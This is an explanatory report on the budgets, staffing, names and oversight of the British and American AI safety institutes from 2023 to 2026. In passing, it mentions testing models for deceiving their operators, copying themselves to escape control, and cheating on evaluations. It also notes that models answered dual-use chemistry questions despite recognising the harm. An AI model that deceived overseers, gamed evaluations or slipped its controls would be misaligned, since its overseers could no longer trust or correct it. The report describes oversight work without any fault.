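# Budgets and staffing of government AI safety institutes, 2023–2026

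## What the institutes are and how they are funded

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and studies their risks on behalf of a government. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded one in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. In May 2024 a group of governments including Japan, Canada and Singapore agreed to link such institutes in a network. The British institute developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

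### Testing, research and advice

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that founded the British institute, gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic research on their safety, and passing information among governments, companies, academics and the public. An evaluation here means a systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. DSIT planned to begin by testing four areas: whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon, what harm it might do in society through persuasion or bias, how easily an attacker could get round its safeguards, and whether it had abilities, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself, that might let it escape human control.

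One example of the procedure is DualChem, a chemistry test published in October 2026. The US institute developed it with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how it works. Experts compiled 600 realistic questions, on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale then tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. Typical accuracy was about 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, was most surprised that models often recognised a question's possible harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the underlying skill. A model that answers written questions correctly may still be unable to help a beginner make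 something dangerous, so accuracy scores alone support only a guarded conclusion about real-world risk.

The institutes do much of their testing before a company releases a model, so that there is time to fix weaknesses. They run other tests after release, and they need no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both institutes have examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

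Evaluation is distinct from alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. An evaluator might measure how often a model deceives the people overseeing it, while an alignment researcher would look for a way to train it to deceive them less. The AI Security Institute works on both, and on "control", the study of how to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned. It also funds outside researchers, with more than £15 million in grants. The American centre has a narrower list of duties. Those given on its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include evaluating capabilities that bear on national security, comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The list does not name alignment, although the centre's researchers have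 written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which alignment researchers also study.

Advising government is the institutes' least visible work. The British institute briefs policymakers at home and in allied countries, and some of this advice is occasionally made public. For example, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. The American centre works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, and represents US interests in discussions of AI standards and regulation abroad.

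### Access without legal powers

Neither institute is a regulator. DSIT wrote in 2023 that its new body would not determine government regulation, certify any system as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. By DSIT's definition, an evaluation is neither a pass/fail test nor a condition of deployment. If testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and ministers, but they cannot keep the model off the market. It is unclear whether this arrangement will last in Britain. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as being on a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder.

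The institutes also rely on companies for access to their AI systems. DSIT acknowledged that the British institute's research would depend on access to frontier systems. At that stage, leading companies had only pledged priority access to the institute's predecessor, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. In the United States, companies provide access through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first on 29 August 2024, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed later, as Knowledge Hub Media reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements*.

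In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that supports this system but keeps it voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) explains that the order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Under the accompanying framework, the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* described developers as "voluntold", with some justification, since a company that sells to the government or fears regulation may feel that it has little choice. But this pressure depends on the politics of the moment, as a legal duty would not. A larger budget can pay for an institute's researchers and computers, but the institute still needs the developer's permission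 to access an unreleased model.

### Names and dates

The same two bodies appear in the records under seven names.

| Country | Name | In use from | How the name came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | Announcement by the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary |
| UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | 7 September 2023 | The taskforce's first progress report |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | DSIT policy paper, at the Bletchley Park summit |
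| UK | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 | Announcement by the Technology Secretary |
| US | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Commerce Department, after Executive Order 14110 |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 | Announcement by the Commerce Secretary |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | By 12 October 2026 | Follows Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 |

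The American centre's latest name follows Executive Order 14434, published as The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their communications, websites and policy documents, while existing statutes, contracts and grants keep the old wording. NIST had retitled its topic page on AI by the day after the order. The centre's new name appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) on 12 October, so the change probably happened in the two weeks after the order.

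The order uses "superintelligence" to cover the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, not the hypothetical AI far beyond human ability that researchers commonly mean by the word. The centre's new name therefore does not by itself change which systems it may test.

Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) concerns a new body at the centre of government, not the 2023 taskforce.

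### Where each body sits

The British institute was part of DSIT from the start, with no separate legal existence. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), described itself in its first progress report as a start-up inside government, but one that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant, was the taskforce's Accounting Officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for how a department uses its money. The taskforce's spending was included in DSIT's annual accounts and subject to the usual Treasury controls. The institute inherited this arrangement and became a DSIT directorate.

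The institute remained in DSIT until July 2026, when Burnham, newly in office, dissolved the department and moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) outlines the wider reorganisation. The institute's spending before the move therefore falls under DSIT, and later figures should appear in the new office's accounts.

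The American institute is a centre within NIST, which answers to the Secretary of Commerce. It originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The centre continued after the revocation because the Commerce Department could keep it running under NIST's existing powers. Neither country passed a law to found its institute, so both were quick to set up, and ministers and presidents have been able to rename, redirect or move them without asking the legislature.

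### How public money reaches them

Reports on the institutes' finances often do not distinguish between announced sums, yearly budgets and actual spending. An announced sum, such as the £100 million with which Britain launched its taskforce, is a political commitment that may cover several years or include money already promised. A yearly budget is the amount a department allots to a body for one financial year; the AI Security Institute puts its own at £66 million. Actual spending is what the body has used by the end of the year. It can fall well short of the budget if posts stay vacant or a contract is delayed, and the public usually learns of it only months later, from audited accounts.

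The British government's financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March. The Treasury sets each department's spending limits at periodic spending reviews, usually for several years at a time. Parliament then approves the money each year, under broad headings, through documents called Estimates. The department divides its total among its directorates, so the institute's share is largely an internal decision, and promises for future years are not firm. In 2023 DSIT promised to keep the institute's funding at its 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, but only if the institute could show that it still needed that much public money.

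The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025. The British year 2025–26 overlaps with two American fiscal years for six months each, so comparisons between the countries are approximate even before currency conversion.

Congress establishes programmes and funds them in separate laws. An authorization establishes a body or programme and may cap its funding, but provides no money. An appropriation provides money for a purpose in a given fiscal year. If Congress authorized $50 million a year for a testing centre but appropriated nothing, the centre would exist in law but have no money. An agency may also fund a centre that no authorization mentions, provided that the work falls within the agency's general powers and Congress has funded the agency. The US institute began this way. Its money comes from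 NIST's appropriation, and Congress can indicate how much of the total it wants the institute to have, as it did with a sum of $10 million.

The President's budget request is a proposal made before Congress appropriates money, and Congress often ignores it. After the appropriation, NIST "obligates" the money when it signs a contract or hires staff, and pays it out later. The amounts requested, authorized, appropriated, obligated and paid for the same programme in a single fiscal year can therefore differ without any of them being wrong.

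Congress often fails to pass its appropriations by 1 October, when the fiscal year begins. It then usually adopts a continuing resolution, a temporary law that extends the previous year's funding, in most cases at the same rate, for weeks or months and occasionally for the whole year. Without one, much of the government has to shut down. An established programme can keep operating under a continuing resolution but cannot easily grow, because such laws generally forbid agencies to start new activities. A new programme may have no previous funding to extend. The US institute was created in November 2023, a month into the fiscal year, and the previous year's law contained no money for it.

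Some resources barely appear in either country's figures. The British institute has priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion. The government provides these for a much wider group of researchers, so the full sum doesn't belong in the institute's budget, but the access still adds to its resources. The American centre produced its chemistry test with Scale under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory and a company share staff and facilities. Scale's contribution let the centre do more without a new appropriation.

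### The available evidence

Evidence on how the institutes have fared comes from budget documents, job advertisements and staff counts, official statements, the institutes' publications, press reports and insiders' accounts, comparisons with other countries, and data on researchers' careers. These sources can conflict even when each is accurate. A budget may rise in a year when experienced people leave, and an institute may change its name many months before its research changes, or without changing its research at all. Staff totals depend on who is counted; the British institute advertises "100+ technical staff", which excludes its policy and operations teams. Some official pages are out of date. In October 2026, three months after the government abolished DSIT, the institute's home page still described it as a directorate of that department.

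## UK budget records

The British institute's first funding came six months before the institute was established. On 24 April 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on huge amounts of data and able to perform many tasks. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, assigned the money to "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", to create opportunities for British innovators. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months.

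Safety was one of several aims. Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop in AI systems, and the government wanted the country to set an example to the world in AI safety. But much of the reason for the safety work was commercial, since businesses and the public would adopt these systems sooner if they trusted them. A reader of the April spending plan alone would have expected contracts for infrastructure and public services, but probably not a laboratory that tested other companies' models.

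### How the purpose of the £100 million moved

Eight weeks later the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. The second press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research the team's priority in the months before the Bletchley summit. The team would also contribute to international safety standards. The government still wanted the taskforce to build British capabilities in foundation models, but the release no longer mentioned procurement or the public service pilots. The funding was still an "initial" £100 million, and the government gave no new breakdown to match the new priorities.

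In November 2023, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The department kept the taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capabilities, as policy work. In its paper on the change, the department did not explain how the £100 million would be split between the institute and this policy work. It cited the full amount as evidence that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country, although the government had first intended at least part of it for procurement.

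The £100 million is best treated as the most the institute could have inherited from the April announcement. It is not a first-year budget, because it came with no end date, and it was never solely for safety. No law tied the money to a particular use, so ministers could easily change its purpose, and a later minister could have changed it back. Researchers who joined in 2023 welcomed the change because it turned an industrial policy fund into a safety research team.

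### A promise for the rest of the decade

The November paper also contained the first long-term funding commitment to the institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised the institute "a continuation of the Taskforce’s 2024 to 2025 funding as an annual amount" until the end of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". The money would come from the government's research and development budget, which was due to reach £20 billion the following year.

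The paper did not state the amount of the 2024–25 funding, so readers could not work out how much the government had promised. The promise was worth £50 million a year if the £100 million was meant to be split equally over two years, and considerably more if most of it was for 2024–25. The paper also made no allowance for inflation, which reduces what a fixed annual amount can buy each year.

The condition made it easier for a later government to defend a cut, although a policy paper does not bind later governments anyway. It placed the burden of proof on the institute but set no test of need, review date or independent judge. A new minister could halve the budget and still claim to have kept the promise, on the grounds that the institute had not shown that it needed the rest. Ministers might have argued, for example, that companies and universities were now doing enough testing themselves.

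Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and promised more for the institute than they had. In *FST letter on AI governance*, Livermore (2024) told a member of the House of Lords that the government was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute and to making it a statutory body, one established by an Act of Parliament. Spencer Livermore was a Treasury minister, which gives the statement some weight, but he named no sum. (The letter is dated 27 January 2024, which must be a slip for 2025, since it refers to a convention that Britain signed in September 2024.) The institute was still an ordinary part of DSIT when the government moved it in July 2026.

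The institute has no separate line in its department's accounts, which a statutory body would normally have. A minister can also abolish it without going back to Parliament, because it has no statutory status.

### The £66 million and the plan to 2030

Actual budget figures appeared in 2025, beginning with the government's Spending Review in June. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that DSIT received £2 billion, including £240 million for the institute, to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding AI use and development.

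At the end of October, DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures behind that total. The institute had £66 million for 2025–26 and would receive £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Those four later years add up to the £240 million in the Spending Review, which the department's 2025–26 annual report also lists as "continued investment". All three sources describe the same £240 million, so adding their figures together would overcount the funding.

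The plan was secure by the standards of government research funding, since it ran to the same end point as the 2023 promise, but it cut the budget by 9% in the first year and then held it flat in cash terms. At an illustrative inflation rate of 2%, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025–26, roughly a sixth less than the institute's £66 million. In a footnote, DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations", which is hard to reconcile with Livermore's promise of growth nine months earlier.

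DSIT listed nine organisations and programmes in the same table, and seven of them would have more cash in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. These include UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, and the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards. Only the institute and the British contribution to European Union programmes would have less. The EU contribution would fall because Britain was winding down a temporary guarantee scheme and expected an automatic correction to its payments. DSIT gave no reason for the institute's reduction. The £66 million may have included one-off costs, although the table does not list any separately.

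It is unclear whether £60 million a year kept the 2023 promise. It did if the 2024–25 budget was £50 million, but not if it was £80 million. The October plan does not mention the promise, so the government apparently never had to invoke the escape clause.

The AI Security Institute's website gives its funding as £66 million "per financial year", alongside "long-term resourcing commitments". This matches DSIT's budget for the institute only in 2025–26. The October 2025 plan provides £240 million over the following four years, £24 million less than it would at £66 million a year. The website figure is therefore best read as the budget for one year rather than a continuing annual rate.

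### The additional £120 million

The government dropped its plan for a flat budget after about a year. On 24 October 2026, four days before new Chancellor John Healey's first Budget, it announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for testing new AI systems, researching their capabilities and risks, and developing technical standards. It is the first funding since the Spending Review that clearly goes beyond maintaining the institute's existing work.

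The Treasury did not state how many years the £120 million covers, or what it is additional to. The omission is noticeable because the same announcement included £10 million "per year" for research on how AI will change jobs. The most natural baseline is the existing plan of £60 million a year. On that assumption, the effect depends heavily on the period:

| Period of the £120 million | Extra per year | Total per year, with the existing £60 million |
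|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million |
| Three years, 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30 million | £90 million |

These are calculations from an assumed baseline, not government figures. The three-year version seems the most plausible, since it would start with the next financial year and end when the current plan does. Even the four-year version would raise the annual budget by half. If the institute used a large one-year sum to hire permanent staff, it would have trouble paying them afterwards, so the period would matter at least as much as the total to a researcher considering a job there.

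The funding period could also change. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a ten-year plan and to the next spending review. Until that review, the additional money is one Chancellor's commitment within a plan that the government already intends to revisit.

The institute's £120 million was part of a much larger package, whose totals in press reports are easy to mistake for the institute's own funding. Two days before the Budget, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) put the total at more than £600 million. By Budget day it was more than £700 million, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). The institute's share is about a sixth of the later figure. The rest included £165 million for defence against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and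 £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies.

Koopman describes one of the smaller items, a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The institute already tests models for that danger. The new unit has a separate budget and will deal with incidents, whereas the institute mainly measures whether they could happen. The two bodies will probably want to hire many of the same people.

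### What the government announced, budgeted and spent

The table below compares the figures. Announced sums appear under the year ministers announced them, which is often not the year the institute receives the money. A gap means that no document cited here gives a separate figure for the institute.

| Financial year | Announced | Budgeted | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £100 million for the taskforce, period unstated | Gap | Gap |
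| 2024–25 | Up to £8.5 million in research grants | Gap | Gap |
| 2025–26 | £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £66 million | Gap |
| 2026–27 | Additional £120 million, period unstated | £60 million before the addition | Year still in progress |
| 2027–28 | None yet | £60 million before any addition | Future year |
| 2028–29 | None yet | £60 million before any addition | Future year |
| 2029–30 | None yet | £60 million before any addition | Future year |

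The last column is the weakest part of the evidence. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026) divides its total spending of £15,506 million among broad headings such as "science and research" (£2,516 million) and "capability" (£269 million), with no separate heading for the institute. At £66 million, the institute's spending would be about 0.4% of the total, small enough to go unnoticed within a larger heading.

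Papers sent to Parliament during the year are no more helpful. DSIT's memorandum to the UK Parliament on its revised budget for 2025–26 explains an extra £40.54 million for AI Exemplars, a programme of AI projects in government, because that was a change to the agreed plan. Its list of capital spending areas has no line for the institute, even though the Treasury classes research and development as capital. This made the AI Exemplars increase easier for Members of Parliament to examine than the institute's £66 million budget, which had stayed the same.

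Spending can differ greatly from a budget. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits government departments for Parliament, found that DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, about 11 times the institute's annual budget. The institute itself may not have underspent, since the shortfall could have arisen entirely in larger programmes.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk research, is a closer comparison because it has its own budget line. DSIT planned £184 million for the agency in 2025–26 and recorded spending of £152 million, about 17% less. Part of that difference may arise because the two figures cover different things. The institute might well have had a similar underspend.

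DSIT called the allocations in its plan "a guide" that would not necessarily match spending at the end of each year. It had also given itself the freedom to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspent and reduce investment that was not delivering the expected results. The institute could therefore gain money if another programme was delayed, or lose money if its own hiring was slow.

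DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request put the department's cost for the two-day Bletchley summit at £27.7 million in 2023–24. This is an exact spending figure from the institute's early period, but it covers the summit rather than the institute. It is more than a quarter of the £100 million that launched the taskforce, and DSIT did not state whether any of the summit money came from that sum.

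The institute's move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet splits its 2026–27 spending between two sets of accounts. Unless the new office reports the institute's spending separately, the total for the year may be hard to reconstruct.

### Grants to outside researchers

Some of the institute's money goes to outside researchers as grants. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, Donelan announced up to £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks, under a programme the institute would direct (Computer Weekly, *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*). In October 2024, a minister, Feryal Clark, said in a written parliamentary answer that the institute's Systemic Safety Grants had a maximum of £200,000 per project (Clark, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). This was probably the programme announced in Seoul, in which case the full £8.5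 million would have paid for 42 grants of the maximum size.

The institute has since added other schemes, including the Alignment Project, which funds outside work on alignment, and the Challenge Fund, which supports research on AI safety and security more broadly. It gives only a combined figure of more than £15 million in grants, without breaking it down by scheme or stating the period it covers. The institute says it can "mobilize" this money, a word that may cover contributions from partners as well as its own budget, so it is uncertain how much of the £15 million comes out of the £66 million.

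An institute that spends £5 million on grants can support researchers in universities and nonprofits without adding permanent posts. When a grant scheme ends, the institute can stop making awards without dismissing its own staff. This makes a cut easier for managers but puts at risk any research project that depends on a second grant. A reduction in grant funding could therefore harm the field even if the institute's staff numbers stayed the same.

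### Computing access

The government has always budgeted for computing separately. In April 2023 the taskforce's £100 million was in addition to about £900 million for a very large supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a set of public machines for AI research. The taskforce was to advise on how to invest the larger sum. The institute then received priority access to the Resource, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. In its report for 2025–26, DSIT listed a further £1 billion to increase the Resource's capacity 20-fold, separate from the £240 million for the institute.

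Priority access is a benefit in kind. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* update describes the Resource as free public computing for researchers, businesses and start-ups. The institute can use the machines sooner than others, but it cannot exchange unused hours for money to fund salaries or grants. Estimating the cash value of the access would require knowing how many processor hours the institute used and what a commercial supplier would have charged for them.

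Experiments that train or run large models can use a lot of computing time, and without public machines the institute would have to rent more of it. Two institutes with the same cash budget could therefore have very different research capacities, which complicates any comparison between countries.

### Why £660,000 is not the cost of a researcher

The institute's two best-known figures are its £66 million budget and its "100+" technical staff. Dividing the budget by 100 gives £660,000 per technical employee, but this ratio does not measure what a researcher costs or earns.

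Part of the budget pays for non-technical teams, equipment, contractors and offices, and grants may come out of it too. If the institute paid out £15 million in grants in a single year, all from its own budget, the remaining £51 million would come to £510,000 for each of 100 technical staff. But "100+" is a minimum, and with 120 technical staff the figure would be £425,000. Both figures still include the other costs.

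Dividing the budget by the staff count can also understate spending per person. The budget excludes the value of free computing, so supporting a researcher's experiments could cost more than the cash figure implies. The £66 million is also a plan for a whole year, whereas a staff count describes a single moment. If the institute grew during the year, its average number of staff was below the final count. The ratio is useful mainly as a rough check that £66 million can support a technical team of about 100, with money left over for other work. Pay bands and vacancies in the hiring records are much better evidence of what the institute offers an individual.

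### Money, quality and independence

UK budget documents are good evidence of the institute's scale, and its multi-year funding plan is reasonable evidence of commitment. Governments of two parties have funded the institute, and the Chancellor under a third Prime Minister increased its budget within months of taking office. It still accounts for only about 0.4% of DSIT's planned research spending for the four years to 2029–30.

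The same documents contain little about the quality of the institute's work. DSIT's report for 2025–26 lists activities, crediting the institute with testing more than 30 advanced models and publishing its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. DSIT placed the institute under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only performance indicator is the percentage of adults who report seeing potentially harmful material online in a four-week period. That percentage would be the same whether the institute found or missed a dangerous weakness in an unreleased model.

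Independence is even harder to judge from a budget. Until July 2026 the institute's money came from a department that was also responsible for promoting the British AI industry and could reduce any research programme it thought was not delivering. The accounts do not show whether this ever influenced a test or delayed a publication. A publicly funded body can also still depend on AI companies. The new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body in the October 2026 package, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute gets its access to unreleased models from the same two companies, and the value of that access is not recorded in any budget.

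## US budget records

Congress first funded the American institute in March 2024, four months after the Commerce Department announced it. The fiscal 2024 appropriations law gave the institute up to $10 million. Two Democratic senators, Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, had written to the Senate Appropriations Committee earlier that year to ask for the money. According to *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024), NIST planned to hire experts in capability evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and to support a joint research centre on evaluation methods and a consortium of outside organisations.

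### Why the first $10 million added less than it seemed

The same year's budget cut NIST's overall funding by more than 10% (Robusto, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*), to $1,460 million for fiscal 2024 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). These figures imply that the agency lost more than $160 million, or 16 times what the institute gained.

NIST had to fund the institute from this smaller total. The institute also depends on the rest of the agency for buildings, administration and many of the scientists it works with. Robusto, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for more NIST funding, reported "major operational challenges" for NIST's AI work and a growing backlog of repairs. He did not break the cut down by programme. Some of the cut may have fallen on construction or on earmarks (money that legislators direct to particular outside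 projects), so AI research may have lost much less than 10%.

### The Technology Modernization Fund

In July 2024 the institute won another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which invests in federal technology projects. The General Services Administration's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* attributes the award to federal agencies' lack of a standard process for evaluating AI systems before using them. The fund's managers expected a central testing service to save the government billions of dollars. This justification concerned safe purchasing by agencies more than catastrophic risk, although many of the tools and tests the money would pay for serve both purposes.

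The fund pays in increments and oversees projects as they proceed. GSA did not announce a payment schedule or repayment terms for the institute's award. A repayment requirement would have made the award, in effect, an advance on later budgets.

It is also unclear how much of the $10 million NIST received. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a transfer of $4.3 million from GSA in fiscal 2025 "for IT modernization", and none for 2026 or 2027. This was probably an instalment of the institute's award, but NIST does not explicitly link the two. If so, the other $5.7 million either reached NIST in the last weeks of fiscal 2024 or had not arrived at all.

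### The fiscal 2025 request and what came of it

President Biden's budget proposal for fiscal 2025 included $65 million for the Commerce Department's work on AI. The passage, reproduced in *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal* (Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues), describes the US AI Safety Institute's planned evaluations and guidelines but does not give the institute a separate sum. According to Robusto's memo, NIST wanted $47.7 million in additional funding for AI research, standards and testing, which the institute would have shared with the agency's other AI programmes. The institute's own increase would therefore have been less than $47.7 million.

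On 23 April 2024, more than 80 organisations signed a letter asking Congress to grant NIST's request in full. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of the letter's organisers, rounded the sum to $48 million. The signatories included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the American Civil Liberties Union, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Some of the companies were asking Congress to fund tests of their own models. They had commercial reasons to do so, because accepted standards make AI products easier to sell and the tests carried no legal penalties.

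The Senate Appropriations Committee agreed to fund NIST's request in full, while the House proposed $83.5 million less. According to NIST, fiscal 2025 instead ended under a full-year continuing resolution. NIST's laboratory programmes received $857.2 million, the same as in 2024, without the increase for AI. The best estimate for the institute is another $10 million. NIST's total fell by $303 million, but Gates and Szakal's figures show that the whole drop came from earmarks that Congress did not renew.

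Money may not have been the main constraint in fiscal 2025. NIST had $51 million for AI but obligated only $38.2 million. Although its AI programme had 81 posts, it employed the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in a year of dismissals across the agency. To catch up, NIST planned to obligate $70 million in 2026, when its new appropriation was $56 million. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the institute may have spent its full share. Even so, a larger appropriation in 2025 would have achieved little unless NIST could also have hired people to use it.

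### The $55 million confusion

President Trump's first full budget request, for fiscal 2026, included no new money for the institute. NIST's table of programme changes says "No increases requested" (NIST, 2025), and the administration proposed cutting the agency's laboratory funding by $150 million. According to MeriTalk, the administration wanted to cut NIST's total budget by $325 million from its 2025 level, but a House appropriations subcommittee proposed $1.28 billion, an increase of about $123 million.

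The final law, passed in January 2026, came with a joint explanatory statement, in which the House and Senate tell agencies how to use their money. According to the statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, including "up to" $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the institute was then called.

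Congress set the larger figure as a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole and the smaller one as a maximum for the institute, so it protected the research as a whole more firmly than the institute. NIST could give the institute $5 million, spend $50 million on its other AI work and still comply with both instructions.

Secondary accounts often blur the distinction between the centre's budget and the $55 million total. Almeida (2026), in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, correctly assigned $10 million to the centre but credited part of the other $45 million to "the AI Safety Institute's work", using the name the centre had until June 2025. Readers who take the two names for separate bodies, or who add the amounts together, can easily conclude that the institute received $55 million, more than five times the real figure. Americans for Responsible Innovation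 made a smaller error by describing the total as "up to $55 million", when that amount was the minimum.

NIST's total funding rose by $690 million, or 60%, to $1,847 million in 2026, but funding for its laboratories fell by $13 million. The increase came from $663 million in earmarks and $40 million for maintaining and repairing facilities. As in 2024, the institute's $10 million came out of a shrinking research budget. NIST said it would protect AI and other emerging technologies and make the cuts elsewhere.

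The money was also slow to become usable. After Congress passes an appropriation, NIST must submit a spending plan for approval. Gates and Szakal's timeline showed the plan still under executive branch review on 27 March 2026, almost halfway through the fiscal year. Managers may have only a few months left to sign contracts or make job offers once the budget is settled.

### The fiscal 2027 request

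In April 2026 the administration changed course and asked Congress for $16 million more for the institute. This was the only increase in a request that would have cut NIST's total budget by more than half. The increase would have raised the institute's budget to $27 million and added 34 posts. NIST wanted $11 million of it for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. It expected to publish eight reports on such tests in 2027 with the increase and four without it, and 12 rather than five by 2029.

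Pay and benefits for the new staff would take only about $5 million of the increase in the first year, partly because NIST assumed it would fill the posts gradually. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, other services and equipment. This split suits a testing body, which has to pay for specialist help and a lot of computing, but it means that staff numbers would not grow in proportion to the 170% budget increase.

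Official figures for the request differ slightly. NIST's submission puts the institute's base at $11 million, although Congress had provided up to $10 million. The extra million is probably the $0.947 million that NIST added to its AI programme for rising costs, since $10 million, $0.947 million and the $16.053 million increase add up to exactly $27 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the briefing paper for a July hearing, also gives a total of $27 million. But Gates and Szakal's June 2026 *NIST Budget Update* shows the institute's budget rising from $11 million to $28 million, apparently because it counts the adjustment for rising costs twice.

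Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations also wanted an increase. In a letter to House appropriators dated 21 April 2026, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), they asked Congress to raise the previous year's $55 million and $10 million but named no new sums. They emphasised American competitiveness and the President's AI Action Plan more than safety. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2024 but did not sign this time, although OpenAI separately asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

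The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST $1,299.8 million, including $725.4 million for its laboratories. The laboratory figure is $3.8 million below the administration's request, so the House could fund the institute's full increase only if it accepted most of the cuts the administration wanted in quantum science, biotechnology and other fields. The bill's total for NIST is much higher than the request because it restores a manufacturing programme and includes $274.6 million in earmarks.

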